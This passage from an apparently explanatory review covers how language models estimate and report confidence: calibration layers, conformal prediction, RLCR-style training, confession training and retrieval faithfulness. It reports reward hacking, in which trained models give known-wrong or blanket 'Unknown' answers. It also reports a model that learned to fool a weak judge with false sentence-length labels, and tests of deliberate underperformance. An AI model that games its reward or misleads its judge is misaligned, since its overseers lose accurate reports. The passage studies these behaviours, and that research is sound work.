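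The AUROC results are less favourable to the combination than Phillips and colleagues' summary suggests. These are the scores on trivia:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Adding semantic entropy to the probe raised AUROC in all twelve pairings of model and question set, while adding the probe to semantic entropy raised it in only five. Many of the differences are within the margin of error for 150 questions. The second classifier may also have relied too heavily on the probe, because it learned from the same examples the probe had trained on, where the probe performs better than it would on new ones.

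A calibration layer can do little when the model is usually wrong. On MedicalQA, the hardest set, the models got only 17% to 23% of questions right, and every method either missed its targets by about 20 percentage points or more on average, or declined to answer at all.

### Which signal catches which error

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by the signal that could reveal them. The name comes from the initials of four kinds of error, which differ in whether the wrong answer repeats across samples and whether the model gives its tokens a high probability:

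| | High token probability | Low token probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer varies** | Drift: caught by consistency or a judge | Confabulation: caught by all three signals |
| **Answer repeats** | Entrenched: caught only by an independent judge | Knotted: caught by token probability or a judge |

A judge here is a language model that reviews the answer. It can catch an entrenched error only if its training differs enough from the answering model's that it doesn't share the mistake.

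Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with four sets of questions, comparing 15 ways of scoring confidence. The errors were mostly of the types he had predicted. Confabulations were the most common type on questions about obscure people, as he expected, but about 30% of GPT-4o's answers in that group were entrenched. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model sometimes settles on a common answer such as "politician" and repeats it.

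No signal worked well on questions with no answer. The models answered 88% to 93% of them with confident inventions, and the best score in each family of signals had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.59. For GPT-4o, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.675 on trivia but only 0.331 on these questions, so the model tended to rate its inventions above its admissions of ignorance. These figures are imprecise because the models gave few good replies to compare with the inventions (only 36 out of 500 for Llama-3-8B).

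A probe on Llama-3-8B did little better. Trained on trivia, it scored 0.72 on more trivia and 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. A probe at an earlier layer scored 0.63 on the unanswerable questions, so the activations held some information that a simple probe could not extract from the final layer. Chauhan recommends sending such questions to a search or a refusal before scoring an answer, which requires the system to recognise them by some other means.

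### What conformal prediction guarantees

Phillips and colleagues set their threshold on labelled questions but claim no formal guarantee for it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that predates language models, does have a formal guarantee. In its usual form, it returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

Take a multiple-choice task with n labelled questions, and call the permitted miss rate α. For each labelled question, compute a score s that measures how badly the model did, for instance 1 minus the probability it gave to the right option. Then:

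threshold q = the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a new question, the system keeps every option whose score is at most q. With 99 labelled questions and α at 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives four options 55%, 25%, 12% and 8%, the system returns the first two.

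The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the set contains the right option. This holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are miscalibrated, but a poor model returns larger sets, which may include nearly every option.

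The guarantee holds only on average. A system could include the right option 98% of the time on easy questions and 58% of the time on hard ones, and still reach 90% if a fifth of the questions are hard. The guarantee also averages over the choice of labelled questions used to set the threshold. With 99 of them, the true rate for any one threshold usually lies between 84% and 96%. The guarantee applies to the whole set of options, so a single answer picked from the set may be right less than 90% of the time.

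Open-ended answers have no fixed list of options. Phillips and colleagues describe an adaptation by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) that makes a claim less specific until it meets the guarantee. A system might replace an exact date of birth with the year, then the year with the decade.

The counting argument fails when new questions differ from the labelled ones. Suppose the 99 questions concern long-standing food regulations and the new ones concern recent corrections. If 30% of the new questions have scores above 0.85, the sets will miss the right option 30% of the time, and readers won't be able to tell from the output. Researchers have proposed adjustments, such as giving more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new one, but these still require some such cases.

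### Asking the same question another way

A model that is sampled repeatedly can make the same mistake each time. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead varied how models reached an answer. They asked nine models 1,433 questions that need several facts, without letting them look anything up. For example, to find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, a model can list the founding members, name their capitals, and compare their latitudes. Each model answered both directly and with the steps written out for it.

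The steps helped weaker models a great deal. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 31.7% to 58.5%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little in most cases, with results ranging from 8 percentage points worse to 5 better. Strong models seem to break up such questions well enough by themselves, and a list of steps can't supply a fact the model lacks.

But the direct and stepwise answers often disagreed, and disagreement was a useful warning of error. Madhwal and colleagues had the system reply "I don't know" whenever they differed. With GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, this separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for asking the model whether it was sure. Repeated sampling missed many more errors, which suggests that the model repeats some mistakes when resampled but gives a different answer when it uses a different method.

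The method still can't detect an error that the model makes by both routes. This may be why it did worse than "Are you sure?" on the CRAG dataset, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.74. Abstaining when either check raised a doubt did better than either check alone, at 0.81. The experiment also used steps the researchers checked by hand. A deployed system would have to write its own, and a bad plan could cause disagreements unrelated to what the model knows.

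### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A calibration layer works best when the questions stay similar and someone eventually learns the right answers. An insurer that uses a model to sort similar claims every week could have staff check a few hundred of them, fit Platt scaling to the results, and refit it as new checks come in. If the model's scores carry some information, the insurer gets usable probabilities and a threshold whose error rate it can monitor.

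A layer fitted on one set of questions can be badly wrong on another, even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked GPT-4o for an answer and a confidence on several benchmarks. On TriviaQA it was right 90% of the time and its ECE was 0.071. On SimpleQA, where the facts are more obscure, it was right 35% of the time and its ECE was 0.450. Chhikara did not test any layers, but one fitted on TriviaQA would have made only small corrections, and would probably have left most of the miscalibration on SimpleQA. Moon's adjustment failed in a similar shift from trivia to obscure questions.

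Repeated confident errors are even harder to correct, because adding more ordinary labels doesn't help much. A model that has learned the uncorrected clause on simulant D2 may give the same wrong answer ten times, with high token probabilities, however it reaches the answer. Temperature scaling would lower its confidence in that answer only by also lowering its confidence in correct answers with similar probabilities. A probe might catch the error if its training examples included similar ones, but whoever collected those examples would already have to know that the published text was wrong.

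## Whether trained confidence holds up on new subjects

Advocates of training hope that a model that learns to judge its own answers in one subject will also do so in others, where a calibration layer often fails. Several teams have tested this by rewarding small models for calibrated confidence on one kind of question and then testing them on other kinds.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of how sure it is, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is the RLVR reward minus a Brier penalty:

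reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 70% confidence scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and a wrong one at the same confidence scores 0 − 0.7² = −0.49.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model can expect:

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, and any misstatement lowers its average reward by the square of the gap. When q = p, the average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average under RLVR. Under RLCR, it earns 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence and −0.6 if it states 100%.

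RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, so even a poor guess earns slightly more on average if the model states its confidence accurately. The trained model keeps answering and reports low confidence in its guesses, which leaves a user or a scaffold to decide which answers are too uncertain to use.

RLCR's reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at a confidence threshold t. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging these penalties over many thresholds gives a reward that never favours a worse answer or a dishonest confidence. RLCR's reward is exactly the average score when t is drawn at random, with low values more likely than high ones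 (a density of 2(1 − t)), and the model is treated as having answered only when its confidence q exceeds t. RLCR thus trains a model for every threshold at once, whereas Moon's models were trained at two or four.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The log score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If developers add it to the reward for correctness, an honest model expects:

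p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, earns 0. The model therefore earns more by giving such an answer than by giving one with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if its values are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

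Tan, Lin and colleagues call the problem confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA, the set of passage questions that Damani and colleagues used, again with some of the paragraphs missing. These are the shares of new questions of the same kind that it then answered correctly:

| Reward | A known wrong answer pays better when the chance of being right is | Easy | Medium | Hard |
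|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | below 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | below 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier or log score alone | anything short of certain | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The hackable rewards did the most damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts, but their effect varied widely between datasets. On DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems, doubling the Brier penalty or adding the log score reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On another maths set and on the original HotpotQA, the same rewards lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. Damani and colleagues had also tried hackable rewards without reporting clear hacking, so a model trained with an incentive to answer wrongly won't necessarily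 learn to do so.

Some of the hacked replies were simply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Such replies are honest, and a developer who wants a model to abstain below 50% confidence might choose the doubled penalty on purpose. But on DeepMath the model abstained on every problem, including easy ones it could otherwise have solved about half the time.

A sound reward doesn't guarantee good training either. One of the other rewards that Tan, Lin and colleagues prove to be safe lowered accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems from 53% to 33%, compared with 51% for RLCR's reward. All these tests used questions like those in training, so they support RLCR's reward but don't show whether the confidence it teaches carries over to new subjects.

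### RLCR against a separate classifier

Damani and colleagues tested that on Qwen2.5-7B. A third of their 20,000 training questions came with both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They trained one copy with RLVR and another with RLCR. For the outside approach, they used the verifier described earlier, an equally large classifier that predicts whether the RLVR copy's answers are right. They then tested them all on six other question sets, covering trivia, obscure facts, science, common sense and maths. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches so far, because both started with the same model and were trained on the same subject.

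| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA → other sets | Brier, HotpotQA → other sets | ECE, HotpotQA → other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.37 → 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probabilities of the answer | 0.72 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.42 |
| RLVR with separate classifier | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.03 → 0.21 |

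On HotpotQA, the classifier cuts ECE from 0.37 to 0.07, which is most of the reduction RLCR achieves (to 0.03). RLCR is almost as accurate as RLVR (62.1% against 63.0%) and doesn't need a second model.

On HotpotQA, the signal that takes the least computation, the token probabilities of the RLVR model's answer, distinguishes correct from incorrect answers at least as well as RLCR does, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.69. The token probabilities are poorly calibrated. Platt scaling would probably have corrected this, but Damani and colleagues didn't include rescaled token probabilities in the comparison. A developer whose model always gets the same kind of questions may therefore need neither RLCR nor a second large model.

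The order reverses on the other question sets, where RLCR keeps nearly all of its discrimination, at 0.68, while the token probabilities fall to 0.60 and the classifier to 0.58. RLCR's calibration worsens much more than its discrimination. Its ECE rises to 0.21, so its confidence is off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the classifier is only slightly worse at 0.24. RLCR's Brier score is 0.21. Giving every answer a confidence of 56% would have scored about 0.25, which is better than the classifier's score.

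The ability to rank answers, which rescaling cannot add, was therefore mainly what carried over to new subjects. A calibration layer would still have to adjust the confidence scores for each new subject.

The experiment also measures how RLVR affects calibration. Before any reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the other sets. RLVR lowered the HotpotQA figure to 0.37, but only because the model got many more questions right (63.0%, up from 39.7%) while its stated confidence remained near certainty. On the other sets, its accuracy barely changed and its ECE rose to 0.46. The published averages imply that its typical stated confidence on those sets rose from about 93% to almost 100%.

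Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better than the classifier. The model writes out its doubts before giving a number, its confidence has to adjust as its accuracy improves during training, and it can use the same internal representations for answering and for judging the answer. To test the value of the written analysis, they told the RLCR model to skip it. Its ECE and Brier score on the other sets both rose from 0.21 to 0.26, roughly level with the classifier. But the analysis isn't enough on its own, since prompting the RLVR model to write one lowered its ECE on those sets only from 0.46 to 0.39.

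RLCR training left some incoherence in the model's confidences. If a question has one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. When the RLCR model answered the same question repeatedly, its confidences in the different answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on other datasets.

The training subject also matters. Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 maths problems. On maths, the classifier discriminated better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On other subjects, RLCR was slightly better, with 0.60 against 0.57 for the better of two classifiers. A variant of RLCR began by imitating 500 analyses of uncertainty based on DeepSeek-R1's writing. It matched the classifier on maths and reached 0.66 on other subjects, but its accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for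 ordinary RLCR.

### A second comparison

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ran a similar comparison, training on maths and testing on six sets of science, reasoning and factual questions. They also tried to improve on RLCR. Their model states one confidence in its answer and another in its reasoning, and they subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- if the answer is right, a weight × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²
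- if the answer is wrong, a weight × (reasoning confidence)²

A lucky answer at the end of reasoning that the model itself distrusts should therefore earn less than one it can justify.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: AUROC, maths → new subjects | Qwen2.5-7B: ECE, new subjects | Qwen3-8B: AUROC, maths → new subjects | Qwen3-8B: ECE, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.34 |
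| RLVR | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 → 0.55 | 0.48 |
| RLVR with separate estimator | 0.72 → 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 0.60 → 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.83 → 0.69 | 0.17 |

Like Damani and colleagues' classifier, the separate estimator discriminates well on maths but little better than guessing on other subjects. But on Qwen2.5-7B, no method discriminates much better than guessing on new subjects, including the two that train the model's own confidence. RL-ARC's Brier score there is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

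Training on maths may be part of the reason. Yet when Lee and Lee trained the same model on HotpotQA instead, RLCR's AUROC on maths and factual questions was 0.57, well below the 0.68 that Damani and colleagues found. The two teams' test sets and training details differed, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. The size of RLCR's advantage on new subjects is therefore quite uncertain.

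RLCR's success on Qwen3-8B seems to come more from preserving an ability that RLVR damages than from teaching a new one. Before reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence already had an AUROC of 0.65 on the new subjects. RLVR lowered it to 0.55, while RLCR kept it about the same, at 0.66.

RL-ARC is clearly better calibrated than RLCR, but the improvement may come mostly from lowering confidence on all answers. Its two penalties reward slight underconfidence. With both weights set to 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right scores best by stating 40%. Lee and Lee also tried each penalty separately on Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty for wrong answers brought ECE on new subjects down to 0.15 with an AUROC of 0.53, while the penalty for right answers left ECE at 0.21 with an AUROC of 0.55. Lowering confidence helps when a model is overconfident, as these models are on unfamiliar questions,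 but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

None of these experiments shows what a model draws on when it states a trained confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked into this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the right option. They then compared the predictions with two quantities. One was the model's actual accuracy on the question, meaning that same probability. The other was its output consistency, which they computed from the spread of probability over the options:

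consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A prediction that follows consistency will be high in both cases, while one that follows accuracy will be high only when the favoured option is right.

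On topics held out from training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. But whether confidence followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

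Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training questions. The held-out arithmetic was easy multiplication, which was hardly new to models trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, differed more from the training data. On science and medical questions, the predictions of the models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions were closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions got further from the training data.

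The models also learned to follow consistency early in training, and accuracy only later. Yax and colleagues compare the two to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how concentrated its own beliefs are on any question, but to learn that those beliefs tend to be wrong in ophthalmology, it has to have seen its own results in that field or a similar one, just as an outside observer would. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that different models' rates of agreement with the same items correlate strongly, so a model could predict much of its own behaviour without self-knowledge, by describing a typical model.

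If this pattern holds generally, training adds little on new subjects to what repeated sampling already measures, and like semantic entropy, it misses errors that a model repeats. For example, a model that has learned the uncorrected clause on simulant D2 would predict success on that question. Yax and colleagues think such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, since a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. The evidence on probes is somewhat more hopeful, since the probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* caught many repeated errors even on a new question set.

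The finding may not apply directly to RLCR. Yax and colleagues' models answered without reasoning and predicted their accuracy before answering. Training also left them unable to answer questions, so each works as a separate predictor beside the original model, which counts as scaffolding by the definition used here. An RLCR model uses the same weights to answer and to judge its answers, and it can reread its reasoning for signs of error. To test whether this gives it information beyond the consistency of its answers, researchers could sample the same RLCR model ten times on each question from new subjects and compare the agreement among its answers with its stated confidence. None of the methods in Damani and colleagues' main comparison, or in Lee and Lee's, measures agreement among repeated answers.

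Even a model that learned only how consistent its own answers are would be useful, because it could report in one reply what otherwise takes many replies to measure. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by training Qwen3-8B to list several answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. For a patient who was coughing blood and had a fever, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases, listing three answers took 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate replies from an ordinary RLCR model. But the answer it listed first was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. On HotpotQA, it used about a third of the ordinary model's tokens and was slightly more accurate.

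### Training a model to confess

Researchers at OpenAI have tried rewarding honesty separately from the answer. After replying, the model writes a confession, a report that lists what a good reply should have achieved and whether the reply achieved it. A language model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. Admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the original reply.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect this to work even with a judge that can be fooled. In one experiment, the model had to write a letter from a chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge became worse at spotting these failures in the letters, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to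 nearly 100%. Once the model points to a sentence of the wrong length, even a weak judge can check it, so telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward.

Confession did carry over to new situations. On tests of misbehaviour unlike those in training, trained models were generally more likely to report the misbehaviour as a failure, instead of saying they were unsure whether it had happened. Results got worse on one test of deliberate underperformance, though mostly in borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying why.

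Confession helps much less when the model doesn't know it has done anything wrong. Barak and colleagues report that models more often fail to confess when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. Yona and colleagues say that the honesty of trained confessions did not extend to factual errors. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding. A model can check a false word count by counting again, but if it wrongly believes the simulant D2 test is optional, it doesn't know there is an error to confess.

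### Released models

Apart from OpenAI's work on confessions, these experiments used models with at most about 14 billion parameters. Evidence about the leading commercial models is harder to interpret because developers seldom disclose which part of their training or scaffolding changed a model's confidence.

RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, scores models on both their diagnoses and their confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. For each case, a model gives a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 4, or replies "I don't know". A correct diagnosis at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored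 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

Knowledge of radiology doesn't fully explain the gap. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of any model, close to that of the radiologists, but not the highest score once confidence counted. Accuracy has risen quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% of cases right on the first version of the test, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. The lab's researchers say that several models would have scored much better on version 2.0 if they had declined more cases. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly everything and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Training a model in a subject evidently isn't enough to teach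 it the limits of its knowledge of that subject.

The score tests when a model should answer more than it tests calibration. Suppose that, as the description suggests, a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at each confidence level, and higher confidence puts more points at stake. A model with a 60% chance of being right then does best by claiming maximum confidence, because its expected gain is 0.6 − 0.4 times the points at stake. It would score lower if it honestly reported middling confidence. A model with less than an even chance of being right does best by saying "I don't know". Under the Brier score, a model does best on average by reporting its actual chance of being right.

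The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate, because the model declines to answer more often. Muse Spark 1.1 was also the best model on RadLE 2.0 at recognising which cases to hand to a human. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4.5 knew more than its predecessor but hallucinated significantly more, because it was more confident in its wrong answers. The Decoder names no training method behind either change, so neither is evidence for or against methods such as RLCR. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by refusing more questions indiscriminately. To distinguish this from better judgment, developers would also have to publish how many correct answers the model lost by refusing.

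## Whether retrieval makes models use evidence

A model that is unsure of an answer can look it up instead of declining to answer. In the usual design, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine finds passages related to the question and the system puts them in the prompt. This involves three decisions: whether to search, whether the passages contain enough to answer the question, and what to believe when they contradict the model's memory. Researchers have tried to improve each decision both with scaffolding around the model and by training it.

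### When to search

The simplest search policy is a fixed rule, such as looking up every question about regulations. Another is to search only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. How well a threshold works depends on discrimination. For example, the imaginary Model B from the discussion of calibration gives 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and gives 30% confidence on 50 others and gets 15 right.

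| Policy for Model B | Searches | Unneeded searches (memory was right) | Missed searches (memory was wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Search below 50% confidence | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Never search | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The threshold halves the number of searches and still triggers a search for 35 of the 40 wrong answers. Model A's confidence never varies, so it would search either every time or never.

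Searching for everything can make a model's answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining questions that don't. Over-searching, or searching when it isn't needed, was most pronounced in reasoning models, in more complex systems, when the search engine returned irrelevant pages, and in long conversations, where one unneeded search tended to lead to more. Models abstained significantly more often when the results included negative evidence, meaning text that counts against the question having an answer. Search engines rarely return such text, since few people write about things that never happened. Remedies that acted on the question or on the retrieved pages reduced over-searching, but the models still couldn't search rationally.

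Developers can also train the model to decide whether to retrieve. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) mentions one example of scaffolding and one of training. FLARE, the scaffold, decides whether to retrieve by predicting what the model is about to write. Self-RAG trains a model to write special tokens to retrieve passages and criticise its own output.

Training with the wrong reward can teach a model to search badly. RLVR, which rewards only correct answers, doesn't reward a model for skipping an unneeded search or penalize it for searching for an answer that doesn't exist. If a correct answer earns one point, a developer could deduct 0.05 points per search. A model with a 97% chance of being right should then answer from memory, because a search could add at most 0.03 points. A model with a 60% chance should search if it expects the results to raise that chance above 65%.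 Like the value-of-information rule, this works only if the model estimates its own chances accurately.

A fair comparison of the three policies would give each the same underlying model, search engine and questions, and count unneeded and missed searches separately. Accuracy alone measures neither, since a model can search needlessly and still be right.

### Whether the passages are enough

After a search returns a text, the system has to judge whether the text settles the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text would be sufficient if it added that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

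The definition does not require the answer to be true. A system can therefore apply the test before anyone knows the right answer, but a false document can also pass. For example, the uncorrected EU clause is sufficient for the question about simulant D2 but gives the wrong answer.

Joren and colleagues had people and language models label whether the text in each of 115 difficult examples was sufficient to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Judging by the published scores, it made eight mistakes, and in four of them it accepted an insufficient text. Checking whether the text contained the known correct answer agreed with the labels 81% of the time, but a live system can't run that check.

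They used this rater to sort the questions in three benchmarks. In Musique, whose questions require several facts, 55.4% came with insufficient text. The strongest models tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, all from 2024) did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. In general, models given insufficient text were wrong more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. Smaller models gave wrong answers or abstained even when the text was sufficient, so better retrieval would not have been enough for them.

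An external filter that blocked every answer based on insufficient text would also block many correct answers, because the leading models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some of these answers came from memory, but the models still got many right after Joren and colleagues removed the questions the models could answer without documents. A passage that doesn't settle a question by itself can still supply information that the model combines with what it already knows.

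Joren and colleagues therefore had a small separate model decide when to release an answer, based on the sufficiency rating and the answering model's confidence. Among released answers, the share that were correct rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. They also fine-tuned a Mistral model with information about sufficiency. It abstained more often but gave fewer correct answers, and the fine-tuning did not easily reduce false ones.

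That is one attempt at training. A reward for calibrated confidence, such as RLCR, may work better, because Damani and colleagues used it to train on questions that often lacked necessary paragraphs. Neither study compared that training with a separate sufficiency rater, which would be the natural test.

### Pushing the model towards the document

Even sufficient text doesn't help if the model prefers its memory. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this without training. At each step the system runs the model twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without, and combines the two sets of logits:

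adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the document − α × logit without it

Here α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model learned in training that the test with simulant D2 is optional, and the system gives it the official text, which makes the test mandatory. "Optional" has a logit of 3.0 without the text and 2.0 with it. "Mandatory" has a logit of 0 without the text and 1.5 with it. If these are the only two options, the model still gives "optional" a probability of 0.62 with the text.

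With α = 1, the logit for "optional" becomes 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 and the logit for "mandatory" becomes 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3.0, so the probability of "optional" falls to 0.12. The document had already reduced the logit lead of "optional", the answer from memory, from 3.0 to 0.5, and the formula applies that shift of 2.5 again. The same logits would produce the same fall if the model's memory were right and the document false.

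A fixed α treats every token alike, although the conflict usually concerns only a few words. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, vary it from token to token:

α = 1.5 × (0.5 × opposition + 0.3 × shift + 0.2 × noise), with a minimum of 0.1

Opposition is the difference between the next-token probabilities with and without the document. Shift is the difference between the model's activations in those two runs, averaged over its layers. Noise compares the prediction the model seems to be forming halfway through its layers with its final prediction. On one set of questions, α averaged 0.84 for tokens in the answer and 0.25 for function words such as "the".

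The main tests used questions whose answers the models already knew, paired with documents in which the researchers had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A control test used the original documents. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Method | Gives the altered document's answer | Gives the original document's answer | Time per token |
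|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt only | 70.2% | 82.2% | 31 ms |
| Context-aware decoding, fixed α | 81.6% | 79.4% | 60 ms |
| AdaCAD, one α per response | 84.2% | 81.2% | 61 ms |
| FIDES | 88.2% | 91.3% | 65 ms |

A fixed α makes the model follow altered documents more often but slightly worsens its answers when the document and memory agree. FIDES improves results in both cases. When half the retrieved documents were random, accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points with FIDES, 12.8 with ordinary prompting and 14.1 with a fixed α. All the decoding methods need access to the model's logits and take about twice as long as ordinary prompting.

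The first column of figures measures how often a model gives the false answer supported by an altered document, not how often it answers correctly. In one example, the document states that helium has the atomic number 1, and the test marks "helium" as correct. A model with a perfect score would give a false answer every time, to questions it could have answered correctly without a document. Yu and colleagues offer FIDES as a way to make models faithful to a document, and they warn that it can faithfully follow wrong evidence.

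### Training on altered documents

Training for faithfulness uses the same kind of material. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a set of 99,094 questions for this training in *Faithfulness-QA*. Their program finds the name, place, date or number that answers a question, picks another of the same type at random, and substitutes it throughout the passage. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori rather than to Saint Bernadette, and a developer would train the model to answer "Kiyomori".

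Ju and colleagues trained no models on the set, so its value is untested. Two of the three published examples have visible flaws. One has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox", so training on it would reward a model for ignoring an obvious sign that something is wrong with the text. In the other, the intended answer is Sri Lanka, but the printed extract still names the Maldives. The quality audit covered 200 passages, all from one of the two sources, and checked only mechanical properties such as whether the new name appeared.

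Context-DPO is an established training method that uses preferences between replies to favour those that follow the document. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, compared it and two other trained methods with three forms of decoding, on the same models and test questions. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the document's answer:

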